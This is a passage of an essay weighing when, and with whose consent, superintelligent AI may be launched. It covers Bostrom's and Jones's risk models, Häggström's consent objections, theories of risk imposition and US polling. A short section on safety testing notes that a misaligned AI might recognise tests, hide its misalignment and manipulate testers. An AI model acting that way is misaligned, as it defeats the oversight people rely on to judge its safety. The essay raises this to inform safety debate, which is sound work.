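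Caution also favours waiting. Few people would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails, even though their life expectancy would stay the same. Bostrom models this by counting each extra year for a little less than the one before, at a rate taken from health economics. In one version, with a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after the launch, this lengthens the wait from 6.7 years to 8.4 (again assuming the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year). The studies behind that rate presumably concerned lives of ordinary length, so it's unclear whether it holds over 1,400 years.

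So far the model has assumed that everyone knows the launch risk. Bostrom also considers a developer who thinks it equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. The developer runs a safety test each time research has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 30% risk has a 30% chance of failing. Even this crude test is informative, because a single pass at those levels would lower the average estimate from 50% to about 20%, while a single failure would raise it to about 80%. The best plan is then to base the launch date on the results, launching fairly soon if the system keeps passing and continuing to work on it if it keeps failing.

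Testing only works if a dangerous system can't recognise the test and behave well during it. Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence may understand its situation well enough to hide its misalignment, which would make passing the test much weaker evidence of safety. Bostrom adds that testing is useful only if the people in charge are willing to delay when the results are bad.

### Does priority for the worst off mean hurrying?

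Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Bostrom argues that this favours launching advanced AI earlier, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain. The old and the sick also can't wait decades for the risk to fall.

Some might object that someone who reaches 70 has already had a full life, so a launch mainly endangers the young. Bostrom thinks people hold this view because old age today often brings pain and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would trade at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health. This suggests that they valued the time highly.

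He is persuasive about the old but less so about the poor. In his model, a successful launch gives everybody 1,400 years of life, but a clinic that can't get antibiotics today might wait a long time for rejuvenation therapy, and its patients would face the launch risk from the first day. If the therapy reached only the rich, giving priority to the worst off would be a reason to delay.

### Would riches justify the risk?

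Bostrom measures the benefits mostly in years of life. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts with income. In his first model, AI makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of human extinction. He asks how long society should keep using it.

How much risk the benefits could justify depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption shrinks as people consume more, which economists call the curvature of utility. For example, a second pair of shoes adds more to a person's well-being than a fiftieth. Economists measure this curvature with a number, γ (gamma). When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. When γ is 2, well-being has an upper limit, however much people consume.

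If running the AI carries a 1% risk of extinction each year and γ is 1, society should run it for 40 years. Consumption would grow 55-fold, but the total risk of extinction would be one in three. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should never start the AI at either value of γ. Jones says he made up the yearly risks to illustrate the trade-off.

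The ceiling matters so much because people are already close to it. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. If γ is 2, the average American already has six-sevenths of the well-being that unlimited consumption could provide. Even infinite wealth would then justify at most a one-in-seven chance of death, and Jones's limit is half that, because ordinary growth would bring some of the same gains without AI.

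A second model has a single launch risk, as Bostrom's does. These are the highest risks that Jones finds worth taking:

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Halving the death rate, which in this model doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, justifies more risk than infinite wealth does when γ is 2 or 3. The limit on how much wealth can improve people's lives doesn't apply to living longer, and people can weigh extra years directly against the chance of dying. Jones finds the results for γ of 1 or less unappealing because, with infinite consumption, they would justify any risk short of certain extinction. If he is right to prefer the higher values, wealth alone can justify a launch risk of a few per cent, and any case for accepting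 20% or more has to depend on longer lives.

People far from the ceiling are an exception. Jones notes that someone very poor gains much more from extra consumption and could reasonably accept a bigger gamble. But lifting people out of poverty takes far less than infinite wealth, and it can be done without risking everyone's life.

### What changes if future people count?

All of Bostrom's limits so far assume the person-affecting view. On the impersonal view, extinction also prevents every good life that could have followed. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, tried to estimate the size of that loss. The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

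Bostrom concluded from this that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of ten million years uses up 1% of a billion-year future, whereas extinction loses all of it. So cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The delay does have to end, though, because a civilisation that never used its chances would also have lost most of its potential, which is also an existential catastrophe.

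We can adapt the stopping rule to this view, where what matters is whether humanity survives until the launch, not whether particular people do. We replace each person's yearly chance of dying with h, the yearly chance that something other than AI causes an existential catastrophe. If a successful launch makes humanity secure, m₁ drops out and the stopping point becomes h / (h + s). Suppose h is 0.1%, a figure chosen only for illustration. If the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, it is worth waiting 39 years, until the risk is about 1%. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the same two dangers and reports being surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

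#### Superintelligence as protection

One argument for haste deserves to be taken seriously even on the impersonal view. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also from 2003, Bostrom argued that if superintelligence is feasible, somebody will probably build it sooner or later, so humanity will have to face that risk anyway. A superintelligence that turned out well could then protect people from other dangers, such as weapons made with advanced nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive the risks of both technologies. He concluded that it seemed best to build superintelligence as soon as possible, but "with great care".

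Suppose nanotechnology carries a 10% risk and superintelligence a 20% risk. Building superintelligence first leaves a total risk of 20%, and building it second leaves 28%. But if the extra time lets researchers halve the risk from superintelligence, building it second leaves only 19%. So the argument depends on how much safer the delay would make superintelligence. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) states that delay tends to lower the total risk when the risk from AI is large compared with all other risks combined, and to raise it when the risk from AI is comparatively small.

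#### The long reflection

Even a superintelligence that does what people ask could permanently set the future before they have decided what they want. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in his book *The Precipice* that humanity shouldn't rush that decision. *What is existential security* explains that he wants humanity first to reach a state in which existential risk is low and stays low, then to hold a "long reflection" on what is worth doing, and only then to pursue it. According to *Long reflection*, suggestions for how long the reflection might take range from centuries to millions of years.

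Ord's proposal for a long reflection could count in favor of building superintelligence as well as against it. A risk of 0.1% a year adds up to 63% over a thousand years, so people need lasting safety before they can think for that long, and a superintelligence might help provide it. It might also shorten the thinking. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that people could ask a superintelligence to estimate what they would conclude after very long deliberation. They would have to trust it a great deal, since they couldn't check the answer without doing the deliberation themselves. The long reflection does rule out a launch that quickly settles humanity's future for good.

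#### Why did Bostrom's advice change?

*Astronomical Waste* already contained a section on the person-affecting view, in which Bostrom wrote that its supporters should emphasise speed, because they need people now alive to survive until the benefits arrive, as well as humanity itself to survive. The 2026 paper develops that remark into a set of models. Centuries of reflection would not help anyone who will be dead in 40 years, even though they would be a negligible delay in a future lasting a billion years.

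One of Jones's results seems to conflict with this. When he gives the future much more weight and assumes that AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, even with γ at 3. But in his model, society must either use the AI now or forgo its medical benefits for ever. The model also holds the birth rate constant, so longer lives increase the population in every later generation. He notes that it might be better to delay until the risk is lower. If people can have the same benefits later, giving the future more weight is a reason to wait.

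### Objections to the calculations

#### They leave out future people

Häggström finds it striking that Bostrom, who did so much to make people think about the far future, now counts only people alive today. He regards this stated restriction as a "deniability clause" because policymakers may act on the conclusion, and Bostrom can then say he never recommended it.

In a note added to an online version of the paper, Bostrom warns that other important factors affect which timing is best overall, and that he might never do the impersonal analysis he had planned. Discussing the paper, he has said that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct, but that it may be part of a more plausible mixture of views and is worth examining separately. He also thinks it describes how governments act better than the impersonal view does, since they spend much more on current citizens than on people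 who might live in the distant future.

He may be right about governments, but caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist. Even a little concern for them would justify a much longer wait. If people would sacrifice a tenth of their own life expectancy for later generations, they could wait about 20 years in the worked case instead of 9.5, and the launch risk would fall from 19% to about 7%.

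#### People don't want what the model assumes

Häggström also doubts that the calculations reflect what people care about. He doesn't expect the average person to accept a 95%, 20%, or even 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years.

Bostrom considers some wishes that go beyond one's own survival. A grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchild's sake, but a young man might want an earlier one to save his parents, and Bostrom expects such concerns roughly to cancel out. This leaves out people who want humanity to continue after everyone they know has died. He also points out that people may answer differently because they have different beliefs about AI or misjudge their own interests. This is partly fair, since someone who laughs at Häggström's question may not believe that people could live for 1,000 years. But a doctor who can correct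 a patient about an operation's odds of success is in a much weaker position to correct her about how much she wants to live to 1,000.

#### The 97% figure misleads

Bostrom's 97% figure comes from his simplest model, which assumes a now-or-never choice. Most of his paper is about more complicated models. Quoting the figure alone is misleading because nobody faces a now-or-never choice.

Even as an answer to that question, the average leaves out how the years of life are distributed. Imagine a launch that is certain to kill 96 of every 100 people and give the other four 1,400 years each. Most people would call it mass murder, but it passes the test because the average is 56 years, which is more than 40. The formula does cover this case, since Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk in his model can stand for the expected share of people who die. Jones raises the opposite problem with averages.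 From one person's standpoint, a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, but many people think extinction is worse.

The calculation also includes no outcome worse than immediate death. Bostrom notes that misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, and infers that people could accept an even higher chance of misalignment. But survival under permanent tyranny, by an AI or whoever controls it, might be much worse than 40 years of ordinary life.

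### Can a longer life expectancy create a duty?

These calculations show that even a serious launch risk could be worth taking for the people who bear it. If superintelligence would cure ageing and the risk couldn't fall any further, people who care mainly about living longer might reasonably accept a risk that sounds terrible.

That isn't enough for a duty to build. If an operation would add ten years to Ana's life expectancy, she has a good reason to have it, but she does nothing wrong if she refuses. Her surgeon also isn't allowed to operate without her consent just because the odds are good. Häggström complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent at all.

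A utilitarian could supply the missing step by claiming that we must do whatever adds the most years of life. But that principle can also require us to wait, and ordinary disagreement among experts about the risk is wide enough to change which it requires. If the launch risk is 50%, as Irving's estimate might suggest, and is falling by 10% a year, it would be wrong to launch now and still wrong in five years. If the risk is 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, it would be wrong to delay.

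It is also unclear who would have the duty to build advanced AI. Bostrom writes as though someone could choose the launch date for the whole world, though he acknowledges that nobody can. Partly for that reason, and partly because a badly run pause could do harm, he says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

A developer in a race faces different incentives from the ones Bostrom models. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares two racing developers with a planner who cares about both. The planner demands a larger benefit before launching than either developer would, because the planner counts the harm of ruin to both of them. In reality, billions of people would suffer that harm. Binder likewise expects selfish actors to accept bigger gambles than would be good for humanity. To defend its own launch with Bostrom's figures, a company would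 have to count everyone's life as he does and be prepared to wait as long as his formula requires.

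## May developers put everyone at risk without asking them?

In Bostrom's surgery comparison, the patients would be everyone on Earth, and no developer has asked for their consent. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) argues that companies are wrong to keep building more powerful AI when they can't guarantee it won't kill us all. He thinks going ahead without democratic consent is a further injustice.

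### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström imagines you in a taxi with your two closest relatives. A bridge ahead has started to lift for a ship, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström assumes that any sane passenger would say no.

Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was deciding whether to release the model GPT-5. Nobody had a reliable estimate of the risk, far more was at stake than in the taxi, and the driver, unlike Altman, asked first. Häggström thinks each of these differences gives Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has.

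Larger benefits can justify taking a risk, but they don't remove the objection about consent. The story is persuasive largely because five minutes matter so little. Suppose instead that your sister is bleeding to death on the back seat and the hospital is across the canal. A 1% risk might then be well worth taking, and you would probably agree to it. But the driver should still ask, because he would be staking your life as well as his own.

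OpenAI released GPT-5 that month and no catastrophe followed. That doesn't show the decision was sound, any more than a drunk driver's safe arrival shows he was fit to drive. Häggström cites the first nuclear test, in July 1945, as a precedent. Three physicists studied whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They found it very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable". The people who went ahead with the test did not know, as we do now, that an explosion couldn't ignite the atmosphere.

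### Whose limit counts?

Häggström accepts that no one can avoid all risk. Even crossing a street has a very small chance of starting a global disaster, as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped do in 1914. If a model had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths would be 8,000. He finds that number serious but not decisive, because philosophers still disagree about how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous harms.

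The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction that a person would accept from AI. His own is 2%, partly because he hopes AI would save us from other threats. Häggström doesn't state his limit, but he puts the actual risk in double digits and thinks developers must show the risk is small before they deploy anything.

He also warns against applying such a limit to each model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

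Another difficulty with a personal limit is that a launch exposes people with different limits to the same risk. Aaronson may accept a 2% risk for himself while his neighbour accepts none.

### From a veto to a majority

In medicine, informed consent means that each patient can refuse. If everyone a large project might harm could refuse, a single person could stop it. Häggström draws here on Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, who sees no good way to extend informed consent to such projects. Giving everyone a veto would halt the technological progress that has made people richer. But Hansson thinks a procedure without a veto shouldn't be called "informed consent".

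Häggström concedes that requiring unanimous consent would forbid almost everything, a standard reply to the consent objection. He asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his later response to Bostrom, he requires consent from "a solid majority of the world's population". The Statement on Superintelligence, the Future of Life Institute's call for a ban, sets a similar condition.

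Majority consent has problems of its own. If 60% of eight billion people agreed, 3.2 billion would still face the risk against their will. Roughly 30% of humanity is under 18, and most countries would not let them vote. People accept losing votes on taxes or motorways partly because they can win the next one, but after a gamble that might end in extinction, there may be no next vote. There is also no world electorate. A vote among governments would be easier to organise, but it would leave out the citizens of every dictatorship.

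The voters would need good information too, and Häggström doubts that developers can provide it. Even if a model doesn't hide anything during testing, no finite set of tests covers every situation it will meet. A model that is good at manipulating people could also manipulate the testers before they have established that it is safe.

Still, a demand can be reasonable even when it is hard to meet. A surgeon who can't find an interpreter to ask for a patient's consent doesn't gain permission to operate without it. Similarly, the difficulty of asking everyone is a weak argument for letting a company decide alone, though it is a strong argument against giving each person a veto.

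### When may one person endanger another?

Philosophers have several theories of when it is wrong to impose a risk, and a single case makes the theories easier to compare. Suppose a company can launch a system that has a 5% chance of killing everyone. If the launch goes well, everyone alive gets centuries of healthy life.

An absolute right not to be put at risk would forbid developers from launching a risky AI system, but it would also forbid ordinary acts such as making toast, since a toaster fire could kill a neighbour. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two solutions. One limits the right to risks above some threshold. The other lets people infringe the right, but then they owe compensation.

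The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* objects that nobody has found a credible way to derive a threshold, and that it is implausible to set one without considering the benefits. But a vague boundary can still leave clear cases on either side. A 5% risk of death is like playing Russian roulette with one bullet in a 20-chamber revolver, and few people would consider that close to the risk from making toast.

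Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, proposes rethinking what a risk is instead of what a right is. He distinguishes risk as probability from risk as what could normally happen. If making toast kills a neighbour, something abnormal has happened that needs explaining. If developers can't choose the goals that training gives a system, it would be less surprising if the system ended up with bad ones. On this approach, the launch might violate people's rights even if its probability of disaster were well below 5%.

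#### Consent or compensation

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick asks why we don't let people violate one another's rights as long as they compensate their victims afterwards. Part of his answer is that if anyone could break your arm and then compensate you, you would live in fear even if the payment were certain. He also points out that someone who takes first and pays later can keep all the gains from the exchange, whereas the other person could have bargained for a share if asked first.

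Nozick recognises that getting everyone's consent in advance is sometimes impossible or too expensive. For risky acts, he considers requiring compensation either for those actually harmed or for everyone exposed to the risk.

The company in the example can't compensate people after killing them, or pay their heirs, who would also be dead, so it would have to pay everyone beforehand. A 5% chance of losing 40 years of life is an expected loss of two years. Jones estimates that a year of life is worth about six times what an American consumes in a year. On that estimate, each American would be owed about 12 years' worth of consumption. People usually demand proportionally more for large risks than for small ones, so the real price is probably higher. No company could afford to pay that much to everyone in one country, let alone the world.

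The company might answer that centuries of healthy life would compensate people for the risk. But people would receive them only if the launch succeeded, and the company alone would have set the terms. Both of Nozick's reasons for requiring consent apply, because the risk is frightening and the people exposed to it have had no chance to bargain.

#### A fair system

Hansson also starts from a right not to be put at risk, but he holds that it can be overridden when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Traffic roughly meets this condition, since drivers endanger one another but each benefits from being able to drive.

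The launch would be to most people's advantage, but only because everyone in the example shares the benefits. It is much harder to call the launch fair, because a few thousand people would impose the risk on eight billion others, who impose nothing comparable in return and have no part in making the rules. A company could come closer to meeting Hansson's condition by binding itself to share the benefits and letting an outside body block the launch.

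In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson adds that experts often don't realise how much it matters to everyone else that they might be wrong. The company's engineers may treat the 5% as the size of the risk, but to someone outside the company, much of the danger may be that the figure is wrong.

#### Prospects or outcomes

Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. They disagree about when to assess people's objections. Suppose a vaccine will protect a million children from a serious illness but kill one of them, and nobody knows which. Some contractualists, such as Johann Frick, look at each child's prospects beforehand, so no child has a reason to object if the vaccine improves every child's prospects. Others look at the outcome, in which one child has died and the rest have gained.

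The launch looks acceptable if we judge it by people's prospects. On Bostrom's figures, a 95% chance of 1,400 more years is worth far more than 40 years for certain. But people's prospects include more than how long they live. Someone who thinks 80 years is enough, and who cares most that her grandchildren and their descendants flourish, could reasonably reject the gamble.

The launch looks terrible when judged by its worst outcome. The vaccine policy killed one child but benefited the other 999,999, while a failed launch would leave nobody who had gained anything.

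Yet the worst outcome of not launching is also terrible for someone. A five-year-old with an incurable disease dies just as young as a five-year-old whom the AI kills. Contractualists usually compare objections one person at a time, so the deaths of eight billion other people would add little to the case against launching. To condemn the launch, they would need to add that killing is worse than failing to save, or find a way to give weight to the number of people who die.

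Contractualists also have trouble explaining what is especially bad about extinction, since people who are never born can't object to anything.

#### Never stake humanity

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that no one may ever stake the existence of humanity as a whole on a gamble. He thought that a person may risk her own life, but that humanity has no right to commit suicide. If Jonas is right, even unanimous consent wouldn't make the launch permissible, so Häggström's solid majority would be irrelevant.

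Jonas thought a leader may risk everything to save a people from an intolerable evil, but not to improve lives that are already tolerable, which he took to be the aim of most modern technology. Bostrom could reply that ageing is an intolerable evil, since it kills most people. Jonas would have disagreed, because in a late essay he described mortality as a blessing as well as a burden.

Taken literally, his principle is too strict, because it would forbid crossing the street, as Häggström's remark about Sarajevo shows. It is more plausible as a ban on gambles whose danger people can foresee, such as one with a 5% chance of extinction. The principle is less helpful if humanity is in danger whatever we do. If Aaronson is right that AI might save us from other threats, declining to build it also gambles with humanity's existence, and we would again have to compare probabilities.

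### Don't we endanger each other all the time?

In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Nicholas Decker argues that people who object to AI on principle are hypocrites, because we all risk running someone over on the way to work or giving a stranger the flu, and we don't ask permission first. He adds that anyone who argues about the size of a risk has already accepted consequentialism.

Decker is right that there can't be an absolute right against risk. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, according to the World Health Organization, which means a roughly 1% chance of dying in one over a 70-year life. We accept risks of that size from one another.

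His claim about consequentialism doesn't follow. It is wrong to shove someone on a train but fine to brush past them, and the difference is one of degree. Nobody concludes from this that only results matter. Similarly, the size of a risk can help determine whether it violates someone's rights.

Driving also differs from the launch in ways that matter to most of these theories. Crashes happen separately, so survivors can learn from them and demand seat belts or stricter drink-driving laws. Parliaments can change the rules of the road whenever voters want them to. Insurance works because the many drivers who don't crash this year pay for the few who do. No insurer could cover extinction, since nobody would be left to claim or pay.

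It is unjust to impose a danger on others while escaping it yourself, like a factory owner who poisons a river but lives upstream. AI developers avoid this particular injustice, because they would die along with everyone else. But they also stand to gain wealth and power that other people won't, and they decide whether everyone takes the risk.

Decker's other argument is that we are all going to die anyway, so extinction only changes when we die. The same reasoning would excuse murder, because every murder victim would have died eventually. It matters a great deal to a 20-year-old whether she dies now or in 60 years.

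### What about people who can't wait?

Delaying advanced AI also affects people who never agreed to the delay. Some of the 62 million people who die each year might live if advanced AI arrived sooner, and nobody has asked them whether they are willing to wait. If a launch needs everyone's consent, a delay may seem to need it too, in which case neither is permissible because neither has it.

This reply does show that waiting isn't neutral. A decision made only by healthy 35-year-olds would be unfair, and any vote on superintelligence should include people in hospital.

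Even if advanced AI could save many lives, that doesn't show that a company may put everyone at risk without asking them. If Ana is dying, she may try an untested drug because she risks only her own life, but she may not take one that has a 5% chance of starting a plague that kills everybody. If her neighbours stop her, they allow her to die of her disease but don't cause her death, and she has no right to a cure that risks their lives. This argument will be less persuasive to someone who sees no moral difference between causing a death and allowing one.

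But while a year's delay is irreversible for those who die during it, everyone else can reconsider at the end of the year, which nobody could do after extinction.

People who favour delay may still owe the sick something. Nozick thought that a society may forbid someone with epilepsy to drive but must then compensate them for the disadvantage, for example by helping to pay for taxis. By similar reasoning, a society that slows advanced AI for its own safety should probably spend much more on ordinary medical research.

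### What do people say when someone asks?

Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, asked the most direct recent question when it surveyed 1,000 registered US voters in late September 2026. It defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought people would keep little or no control over it.

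The polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026), 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Among Republicans, 63% supported it. The question combined the two policies, so it can't show how many people wanted only the pause.

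Other pollsters have asked whether AI development should pause until certain conditions are met. The Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed 2,000 US adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025, and found that 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, while 5% wanted development as quickly as possible. In Verasight's summer 2025 survey of 1,509 US adults, *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, 67% favoured pausing systems that can outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place".

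Poll answers depend heavily on the alternatives offered. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll that gave 1,007 likely voters a series of forced choices. They preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%, but preferred a temporary ban to no rules at all by 63% to 17%. So a large majority for a ban may partly reflect opposition to having no rules.

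Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, a national survey of adults released on September 30, 2026, offered four options for what US companies should do. Of those surveyed, 47% chose slowing down, and 30% chose stopping the development of powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI without stopping it.

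Some of these pollsters, such as the Future of Life Institute, have a stake in the answer. But the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC got a similar result. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans hold that view and only 8% think AI is moving too slowly.

It is less clear how much people care. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, who wanted the public to decide AI's future, not Silicon Valley billionaires. But AI came last among the 13 issues they were asked about, far below where it would rank in the election Häggström has in mind.

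Even a poll with the opposite result wouldn't give developers consent. When Ana signs a consent form, she knows which operation she is agreeing to, and her surgeon gains permission to perform it. If she refuses, he must not operate. Someone who tells a pollster that she favours superintelligence hasn't approved any particular launch, and she can't give permission on anyone else's behalf. A poll of Americans also leaves out the roughly 96% of people who live outside the United States.

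The polls are more useful for testing claims about what people *would* accept. Decker believes that everyone alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality if offered the choice. Doctors rely on a similar presumption when they operate on an unconscious patient, but only because they can't ask her. Most Americans in the Bryson Gillette survey said no to superintelligence. However, the question Mousicos describes included neither an offer of centuries of life nor a stated chance of extinction, so Decker could still be right about the trade he has in mind.

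## If nobody has to build it, what does "only if it is safe" require?

In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, most Americans surveyed said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. This fits the view that nobody has to build advanced AI, but anyone who does must make it safe. People who share that view can still disagree about what counts as safe and what a developer must do if it can't meet that standard.

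### What the "if" does

A company can build safely, build unsafely or not build. The duty "if you build, build safely" rules out only building unsafely. A tractor manufacturer that never trains a model complies with this duty, so the duty doesn't require anyone to build.

If nobody knows how to build advanced AI safely, a developer can comply with "only if it is safe" only by not building it. The developer can't excuse an unsafe system by saying that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, because leaving the system unbuilt is possible. Similarly, if Tom's brakes have failed and the garage is closed, the rule about brakes still applies to him, so he has to take the bus.

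Much of the debate about AI concerns how to align it. Klotz argues that, for general AI, this presupposes an answer to a logically prior question, whether anyone should build it at all. He is right that safety alone doesn't answer that question. A company that proves its system safe has removed an objection to building it but hasn't given a reason to build it. Alignment researchers needn't presuppose that the answer is yes, though, just as an engineer can test whether a riverbed would support a bridge before the town has decided whether it wants one.

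### Horton's two children

In 2017 the philosopher Joe Horton described a case in which two children face a deadly threat. You can do nothing, save one child but lose both your arms, or save both children and lose both your arms. It is permissible to do nothing, because losing your arms is such a large sacrifice. But it seems wrong to save only one child, because saving the other as well would require no further sacrifice.

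Together, these judgements seem to imply that someone who won't save both children ought to save neither, because doing nothing is permissible and saving only one is wrong. Horton called this absurd result the All or Nothing Problem. His solution is that if you are willing to give up your arms for one child, you ought to save both, and if you won't save both, you should still save one.

Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, objects that this asks more of generous people than of selfish ones. It implies that someone who was willing to lose her arms but kept them would have acted wrongly, while someone who was never willing would not. Pummer thinks you ought to save both children or neither, but if you aren't going to save both, you may save one.

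He supports this with another case. One button saves a hundred children but drops you into a pit of red-hot coals. A second button does the same and also saves another child's foot. It is wrong to press the first button, because you could have saved the foot without suffering any more. But it would be ridiculous to conclude that if you won't save the foot, you must let the hundred children die.

Horton's case shows that an optional act can come with strict duties. A developer can't excuse missing safeguards by pointing out that it didn't have to build anything. If it could test for another month with very little sacrifice, it is wrong to skip the testing. Real safeguards often take money and time, so the parallel isn't exact, but delaying a product is a much smaller sacrifice than losing both arms.

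Pummer's solution doesn't cover a developer that is more careful than its rivals but still not safe. Such a developer might compare itself to the person who saves one child, since it is doing some good even if it could do better. But saving one child leaves nobody worse off than if the rescuer had stayed at home, whereas launching an unsafe model could leave everyone worse off. A closer parallel would be a rescuer who can reach the child only by driving through a crowded market. Pummer's permission to do the next best thing doesn't address how much danger the rescuer may impose on the shoppers.

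### Forrester's gentle murder

In 1984 the philosopher James Forrester published a puzzle about someone who does something plainly wrong but could do it more or less badly. Joaquin (2023), in *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic*, sets out the argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. Smith ought not to murder Jones.
2. If Smith murders Jones, he ought to do it gently, because a violent murder is worse.
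3. Smith does murder Jones.
4. So Smith ought to murder Jones gently.
5. Nobody can murder gently without murdering.
6. So Smith ought to murder Jones.

The second line is a contrary-to-duty obligation, meaning one that applies only if someone breaks another duty. The entry *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives the milder example that you should make amends if you have hurt someone's feelings. Such duties are common and sensible, so it would be odd if they led to a duty to murder.

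Philosophers still disagree about where the argument goes wrong. Forrester suspected the step to line 6, which assumes that if we ought to do something, we ought to do everything it involves. Joaquin rejects that step because he thinks duties attach to commands, such as "be gentle", so the fact that a gentle murder is a murder can't create a duty to murder.

That reply alone would leave Smith with a duty to murder Jones gently, which is still the wrong result. Pummer stops the argument earlier, at line 4. On his account, the second line means only that murdering gently is Smith's least bad option once he has ruled out the right one. It doesn't follow that he ought to murder gently, because he can still refrain from murder.

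A company that has decided to launch a dangerous model is in the same position as Smith. If it is going to launch, it ought to test the model, protect it from theft and be ready to shut it down. This can be true even if the company ought not to launch, and deciding to build the model doesn't give it a duty to build it.

If the company gets its launch risk down to 5% while its rivals accept 10%, it has behaved better than they have. But it hasn't shown that 5% is acceptable, because comparing itself with its rivals leaves out the option of not launching. Its critics can ask for better safeguards and still ask it to stop, just as a doctor can give clean needles to a heroin user without recommending heroin.

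A careful developer would want to be like Horton's rescuer, who may act if he does so in the right way, rather than Forrester's murderer, who does wrong even if he kills gently. Which one it resembles depends on whether it is permissible to impose the risk that remains after the developer has taken care, so we need to know what "safe" means.

### Four meanings of "safety first"

Suppose a company estimates that launching its new model has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people. If the launch goes well, the model will save 300 million people whom safer methods would not have saved. The expected toll is 80 million deaths, and the expected benefit is 297 million lives saved (99% of 300 million), so launching is clearly the better choice if we simply count people now alive.

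The company promises to put safety first. Whether it may launch depends on what it means by that:

| Meaning of "safety first" | May the company launch? |
|---|---|
| A heavy weight in a cost-benefit sum | Yes, if a death it causes counts for less than about 3.7 deaths it prevents |
| A maximum risk | Yes if the limit is 2%, no if it is 0.1% |
| A burden of proof | Only if it can show that the risk is low enough |
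| Absolute priority | No, if the risk must be zero |

#### A heavy weight

If each death that the launch causes counts as much as five that it prevents, the 80 million expected deaths count as 400 million, and the company must not launch. If the weight is three, they count as 240 million, and the company may launch. The weight makes the company more cautious, but it doesn't make safety a precondition, because a large enough benefit can always outweigh the danger. For example, if the model would save two billion people, the company could launch at a 4% risk, even with a weight of five.

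#### A maximum risk

A maximum risk applies no matter how large the benefits are. If the limit is 0.1%, the company must cut its launch risk to that level, whatever diseases the model could cure.

However, a limit gives a company no reason to reduce the risk further once it has met the limit. Horton's case suggests that stopping there would be wrong if a cheap improvement could halve the remaining risk. British nuclear regulators address this by requiring operators to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable.

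#### A burden of proof

So far we have accepted the company's 1% estimate. Suppose instead that experts' estimates range from 0.01% to 20%, nobody can narrow them down, and the limit is 2%. Whether the company may launch then depends on who has to prove their case, even though the evidence is the same. It may launch if critics have to prove that the model is too dangerous, but not if the company has to prove that the model is safe enough, because neither side can prove its case.

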